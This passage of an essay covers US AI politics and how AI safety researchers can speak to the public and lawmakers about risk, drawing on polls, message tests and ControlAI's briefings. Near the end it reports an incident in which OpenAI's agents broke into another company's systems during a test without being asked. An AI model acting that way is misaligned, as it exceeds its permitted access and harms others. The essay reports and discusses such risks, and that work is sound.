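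Neither party has much to gain from the issue at present. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither, Labow reports. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, which might have worried Republicans before the midterm elections. But a poll about AI alone can't show how much the issue matters to voters compared with others, so it is unclear whether that disapproval changed any votes. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about the poll, expected self-driving trucks to take jobs like his and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Research on fear appeals would predict that people who feel this way are more likely to worry than to contact their senator.

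Even a determined majority would face a president who opposed it. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which on this subject would require many Republicans. In early December, the SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer. Public support would have to become intense enough that Republican legislators feared their voters more than they feared Trump, and raising it from 86 percent to 90 wouldn't do that.

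There was also very little time. Less than three months passed between Coxon's resignation and Transformer's account of the bills, and an election campaign took up much of that. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The standards the White House promised under its accord are due four weeks later, so the next Congress may start its work on AI with a voluntary system already in place.

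## What the evidence implies for safety researchers who speak in public

When the next Congress takes up AI, it will hear from chief executives and from safety researchers, who study how to keep AI models under human control. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how people react to warnings from safety researchers, so advice to them has to rely on studies of other speakers, tests of messages and campaigners' experience. Much of that advice is weakly supported.

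### Employee, academic or former employee

Employees and former employees of AI companies can describe models that most academics haven't seen. But listeners may suspect an employee of promoting her employer, and a former employee's knowledge soon goes out of date. Poll respondents favor independent scientists, but no experiment seems to have compared how people respond to the same warning about AI from each of the three groups.

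García Martínez is a policy adviser at ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she writes that some parliamentarians think chief executives are hyping AI to attract investment. She calls this a fair concern and answers it, much as Alexander does, by pointing to Bengio, Hinton and employees who were willing to give up shares to speak publicly. She doesn't report how often this answer satisfies the parliamentarians.

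None of this is a good reason to resign. A researcher can resign from a company only once, and she then loses access to its models and any influence over its safety work. But if she stays, her employer may limit what she can say in public. Whatever her position, she'll be most useful talking about what she has learned from it. An employee can describe a safety test that went wrong, which an academic couldn't, but her signature adds little to a general statement about extinction that Bengio has already signed.

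### Disclosing pay and equity

There seems to be no experiment on how audiences react when an AI researcher discloses how much she earns or owns. Research on other subjects is mixed. Physicians trusted drug trials less when a company had paid for them, but people thought better of companies that admitted benefiting from a good deed. Disclosure could therefore make a warning less persuasive. The better argument for disclosure is that listeners are entitled to know about an interest that might reasonably affect how much they believe the speaker.

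Disclosing a financial stake invades the speaker's privacy and may distract people from the danger. An audience might remember a researcher's $2 million in shares and forget what she said about the model, which would give an advantage to opponents who keep quiet about their own investments. These drawbacks are real, but a rough figure is usually enough, and it will probably do more damage if a journalist discovers the shares later.

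It also helps to explain how the requested rule would affect the value of the shares, because listeners who know only that a researcher owns shares can't tell whether she expects to gain or lose. If a testing law reduced their value by 5 percent, the researcher with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000, but if it kept out competitors and raised their value by 10 percent, she would gain $200,000.

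People outside the companies have interests too, such as grants from donors who worry about extinction. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a coauthor, is a good example of how to disclose them. It states at the start that both writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, that ControlAI staff helped found the group, and that ControlAI could comment on the draft. Readers can then be skeptical of the conclusion that ControlAI deserves more money and still use the figures.

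### Asking for a specific rule

Research on fear appeals, most of it about health, gives moderately good reason to pair a warning with a remedy. A specific request also makes it easier to check for regulatory capture, because critics can see who would have to comply and who would be exempt. ControlAI always makes a request, and García Martínez reports that one in three of the lawmakers she met agreed to support the campaign when presented with "a clear ask". But she had no comparison group that heard the warning without the request.

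The main drawback is that people who agree about the danger often disagree about what to do. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement attracted such varied signatories partly because it asked for no law. Researchers may also know a lot about models but very little about legislation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* mentions a recent British AI bill that experts criticized for its loose definitions and suggests the public should make the problem impossible to ignore while experts write the rules.

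A researcher can avoid most of this difficulty by saying what a rule should achieve without drafting it. "Outside experts should test these models before release" is specific enough for a listener to support or oppose. If her employer is lobbying for the same rule, she should say so.

### The case for refusing to soften the message

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) rejects advice to be more diplomatic, mainly because a request as drastic as a shutdown makes sense only to people who have heard the full argument for it. It also argues that plenty of other organizations already take the pragmatic approach, that many of their staff privately agree with MIRI but water down the message in public, and that audiences know when someone is manipulating them.

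MIRI accepts that it may get fewer invitations in the short term because of its bluntness, and admits that the effects of its interviews and articles are hard to measure. Its last argument is persuasive if the goal is a shutdown, since a politician who has heard only about job losses has no reason to support one. The argument is much weaker for a researcher who wants mandatory testing, which people might support for many reasons.

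Soares also argues, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, that listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief and treat it as shameful themselves, but are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats the danger as obvious and serious. He offers the reception of his book with Yudkowsky as evidence that bluntness works, but this evidence is weak because people who read and praise a book about extinction are not typical listeners. A speaker can also be unembarrassed and still recognize that the danger isn't obvious to the audience.

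Relying on a single argument is also risky. One reader of MIRI's strategy asked why it relied entirely on the claim that alignment, or getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, is hard. There are other reasons to slow down, and a few years of apparent progress on alignment could make the warning look mistaken.

### The case for starting with nearer concerns

Besides their message test, Trippenbach and colleagues cite internet search data to argue that extinction is a poor topic to open with. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The timing suggests that a story about a particular child can prompt interest in regulation that a statement by hundreds of experts did not, though searches are weak evidence of how people will vote.

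*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives a British example of how such a story can lead to a broad law. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful material that Instagram had shown her. A coroner found that online content had contributed to her death, and public attention moved from individual posts to the design of the platforms. The Online Safety Act that followed covers far more than the harm that prompted it, and ministers can extend it without a new act of Parliament.

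The example shows that a narrow concern can lead to a broad law, but that law may not be the one a safety researcher wants. Rules on children's chatbots might do nothing about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. A researcher could spend years campaigning successfully on a more immediate concern without solving the problem that worried her.

The same post reports a Seismic Foundation finding that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, despite more talk of extinction. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, wrote in November 2025 that this concern was steady at around 60 percent in various polls. Different questions may explain the discrepancy. Until someone establishes the reason, the reported fall is a poor argument against extinction warnings.

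### Choosing a message because it is true

Messages about jobs did best in one test and messages about the environment did best in another, but neither result shows what a researcher believes. In *Lying is cowardice, not strategy*, Leahy and Alfour criticize people who would like AI progress to stop but publicly support only milder measures because they think stopping is infeasible. Leahy and Alfour consider hiding such beliefs dishonest, even without outright lies. One commenter replied that the essay assumes a rule about how people should communicate and then calls every violation of it "lying".

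The commenter has a point, because every speaker leaves things out. A researcher who is worried about both jobs and extinction can give a talk about jobs without deceiving anyone. But if she publicly opposes a data center over its water use, while caring little about water and mainly hoping to slow down AI, her allies have a false idea of what she wants. They might reasonably feel used if they found out. A useful test is whether she would be comfortable letting the audience read her private notes on why she chose the message.

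Being honest can also mean giving a less frightening message. MIRI believes superintelligence will kill everyone, so it can honestly say so. A researcher who thinks the chance is 5 percent would mislead people by copying MIRI's tone, however well it worked.

For researchers who worry about both present harms and extinction, the evidence gives some support to starting with a recent incident or a nearer harm and then discussing extinction in the same talk. The most successful script in the 2026 focus groups did this, and experiments have found little sign that extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms. Nobody has tested whether the order matters, though, and people with only a minute to speak may have to choose one subject. Lawmakers already mix the two. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a congressional roundtable where members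 raised chatbots' access to government data and AI-made pornography, and where the discussion also "took a turn toward the existential".

### Briefing lawmakers

Lawmakers are a different audience from the general public because many of them know they need help. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that 52 percent of elected local officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 percent of these officials in 2022 to 74 percent in 2023, and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so the increase can't be credited to warnings, but it shows how quickly officials' opinions can change.

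*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the best experiment on lawmakers. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each legislator received an invitation to a webinar on AI and one of six messages, chosen at random. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of faulty facial recognition. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the comparison group received only basic information about the organization.

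Schiff and Schiff recorded whether legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. Stories raised engagement by 30 percent relative to the comparison group, and expert information did about as well. If 10 percent of the comparison group had engaged, a 30 percent increase would mean 13 percent. Messages about social and ethical effects worked as well as those about the economy and competition with China, regardless of the legislator's party. Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to respond.

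This is strong evidence that a story can attract a legislator's attention as well as a fact sheet can, but weak evidence about what happens afterwards, because clicking on a link is very different from voting for a bill. None of the stories Schiff and Schiff describe was about extinction, and the experiment took place before ChatGPT and before AI became so partisan. A researcher could reasonably conclude that she should bring both a story and the technical evidence.

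Between late 2024 and May 2025, García Martínez of ControlAI briefed more than 70 members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures on the risk of extinction from AI. She found that if she simply said AI could cause extinction, she had to prove it herself, without the standing of a well-known scientist. So before explaining the danger, she showed them the 2023 statement and its signatories, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. The executives' signatures helped her even though she wanted much stricter rules than their companies did.

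The same appeal to authority did badly in AI Impacts' poll of the public, perhaps because García Martínez could answer questions, while poll respondents only had a short text to read. She also advises campaigners to avoid jargon and to give lawmakers arguments they can repeat in their own words, since lawmakers will have to defend their support to colleagues and voters.

By May 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatories, a gain of nearly eight a month. lgonza reports that about 48.5 percent of the previously uncommitted politicians the group had met had signed. Zero Hour, a climate campaign that lgonza considers the closest comparison, gained fewer than four a month, though it had fewer paid staff working on Parliament. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law gained almost ten a month with a far larger staff, but its supporters only had to sign a parliamentary motion.

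ControlAI was told at the outset that lawmakers would never support such strong wording, and these figures show that prediction was wrong. They don't show that leading with extinction works better than leading with something else. The politicians had agreed to a meeting, so they were probably more receptive than those who hadn't. The statement they signed is also milder than the briefing, and a politician could sign it without thinking extinction likely. It says that scientists and company leaders have called preventing extinction a global priority and that superintelligence would compromise security, and it calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation.

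ControlAI could find out more by choosing at random whether each briefing begins with the signatories or with a recent incident. With 80 meetings of each kind, the margin of error on the difference in signing rates would be about 15 points, so ControlAI could detect only a large difference. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes how the political scientist Adam Zelizer used a similar method, randomly giving state legislators information about bills to see whether their positions changed.

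Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, thinks the main obstacle is that most lawmakers have never heard of the danger, not that they have rejected the case (*The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, 2026). The British results fit this, but hearing about the danger doesn't produce a law. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due in September to propose a ban that ControlAI had drafted. Such bills, which lack government backing, rarely become law. The 125 politicians had signed a request for regulation, and some may well oppose a ban.

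### Persuading other researchers

AI experts seem harder to persuade than politicians. In a 2025 survey of 111 of them, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts. These were a piece on the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher; Bill Joy's older warning about new technologies; Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future; and, for comparison, a Wired article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading.

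Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts didn't differ significantly in their effects. Only 87 participants got past this part of the survey, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, the difference between two texts in a simple comparison would have to be about *d* = 0.6 to be significant, so the survey could easily have missed a useful effect. The results do suggest that five minutes of reading rarely changes an expert's opinion greatly.

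Experts who knew less about safety research were less worried. For instance, 41 percent of those with little knowledge of "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15 percent of those who knew it well. Field suggests that unfamiliarity causes some of the skepticism. That may be true, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety.

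Participants rated Russell's text the most convincing. One complained that a text offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to predictions that simply extended a trend. Field also cites earlier interviews by Vael Gates, in which researchers preferred technical material by others in machine learning. A safety researcher speaking to colleagues should therefore probably present an experiment they can examine before describing a scenario. But MIRI argues that the worst dangers may not appear in any experiment until it is too late, so a speaker who sticks to existing results may leave out her main concern.

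### Expressing uncertainty

Researchers have a professional reason to understate danger. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, cite an argument that climate scientists may systematically report lower risks than they believe exist, to avoid seeming alarmist. Critch and Krueger want AI researchers to feel comfortable giving their honest views. Almost nothing could prove a phrase like "AI could potentially pose significant risks" wrong, which makes it safe for the speaker but also makes it sound evasive.

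A number is more useful than a vague warning only if it refers to a definite event. Amodei's 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" did not. A researcher can say what outcome she means, by when, how she arrived at the figure, and what would change her mind. One reader criticized MIRI's strategy over predictions that seem impossible to test. A researcher can answer that complaint directly by naming an observation that would lower her estimate.

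*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends saying that a risk has a 10 percent chance of happening rather than a 90 percent chance of not happening, because people may take the second version too lightly. That may be right about how people react, but a speaker who always picks the more alarming version is steering her audience, and she can easily give both. A long list of qualifications can obscure the warning, though, so it's best to state the main claim first and save the details for people who ask.

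### A company warning, rewritten

Here is an invented warning of the kind that companies often publish:

> Advanced AI may pose profound risks to humanity. We take these risks extremely seriously and support thoughtful regulation.

A safety researcher at one of OpenAI's competitors might say this instead:

> In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, though nobody had asked them to. Congress should make companies like mine let outside experts check the security of such tests beforehand, and report any escape within three days. I own about $2 million in shares in my employer. I expect this rule to cost us some money, but it would cost smaller companies more in proportion. The break-in doesn't prove that AI will kill anyone. I put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2050 at about 10 percent, though this is a judgment, not a measurement. I would lower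 that estimate if several years of inspections found no more escapes.

The shares, the deadline and the estimate are invented, but the break-in is real. It gives legislators something specific to investigate, which a warning about "profound risks" does not. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the incident and the company's response, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

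The rule a speaker asks for also has to fit the evidence. The break-in happened during a test, so requiring outside testing before release, though popular, might not have prevented it. Requiring checks on the security of the test itself would at least address the failure the speaker describes.

The new version is about six times as long as the old one, and a reporter will probably quote only a sentence or two. That is a reason to put the incident and the rule first, though the 10 percent may still end up in the headline. The new version also doesn't answer Newport's objection that people who believe such warnings should stop building the technology. To answer it, the researcher would have to explain why she still works at the company, and better wording won't help if she doesn't have a good reason.
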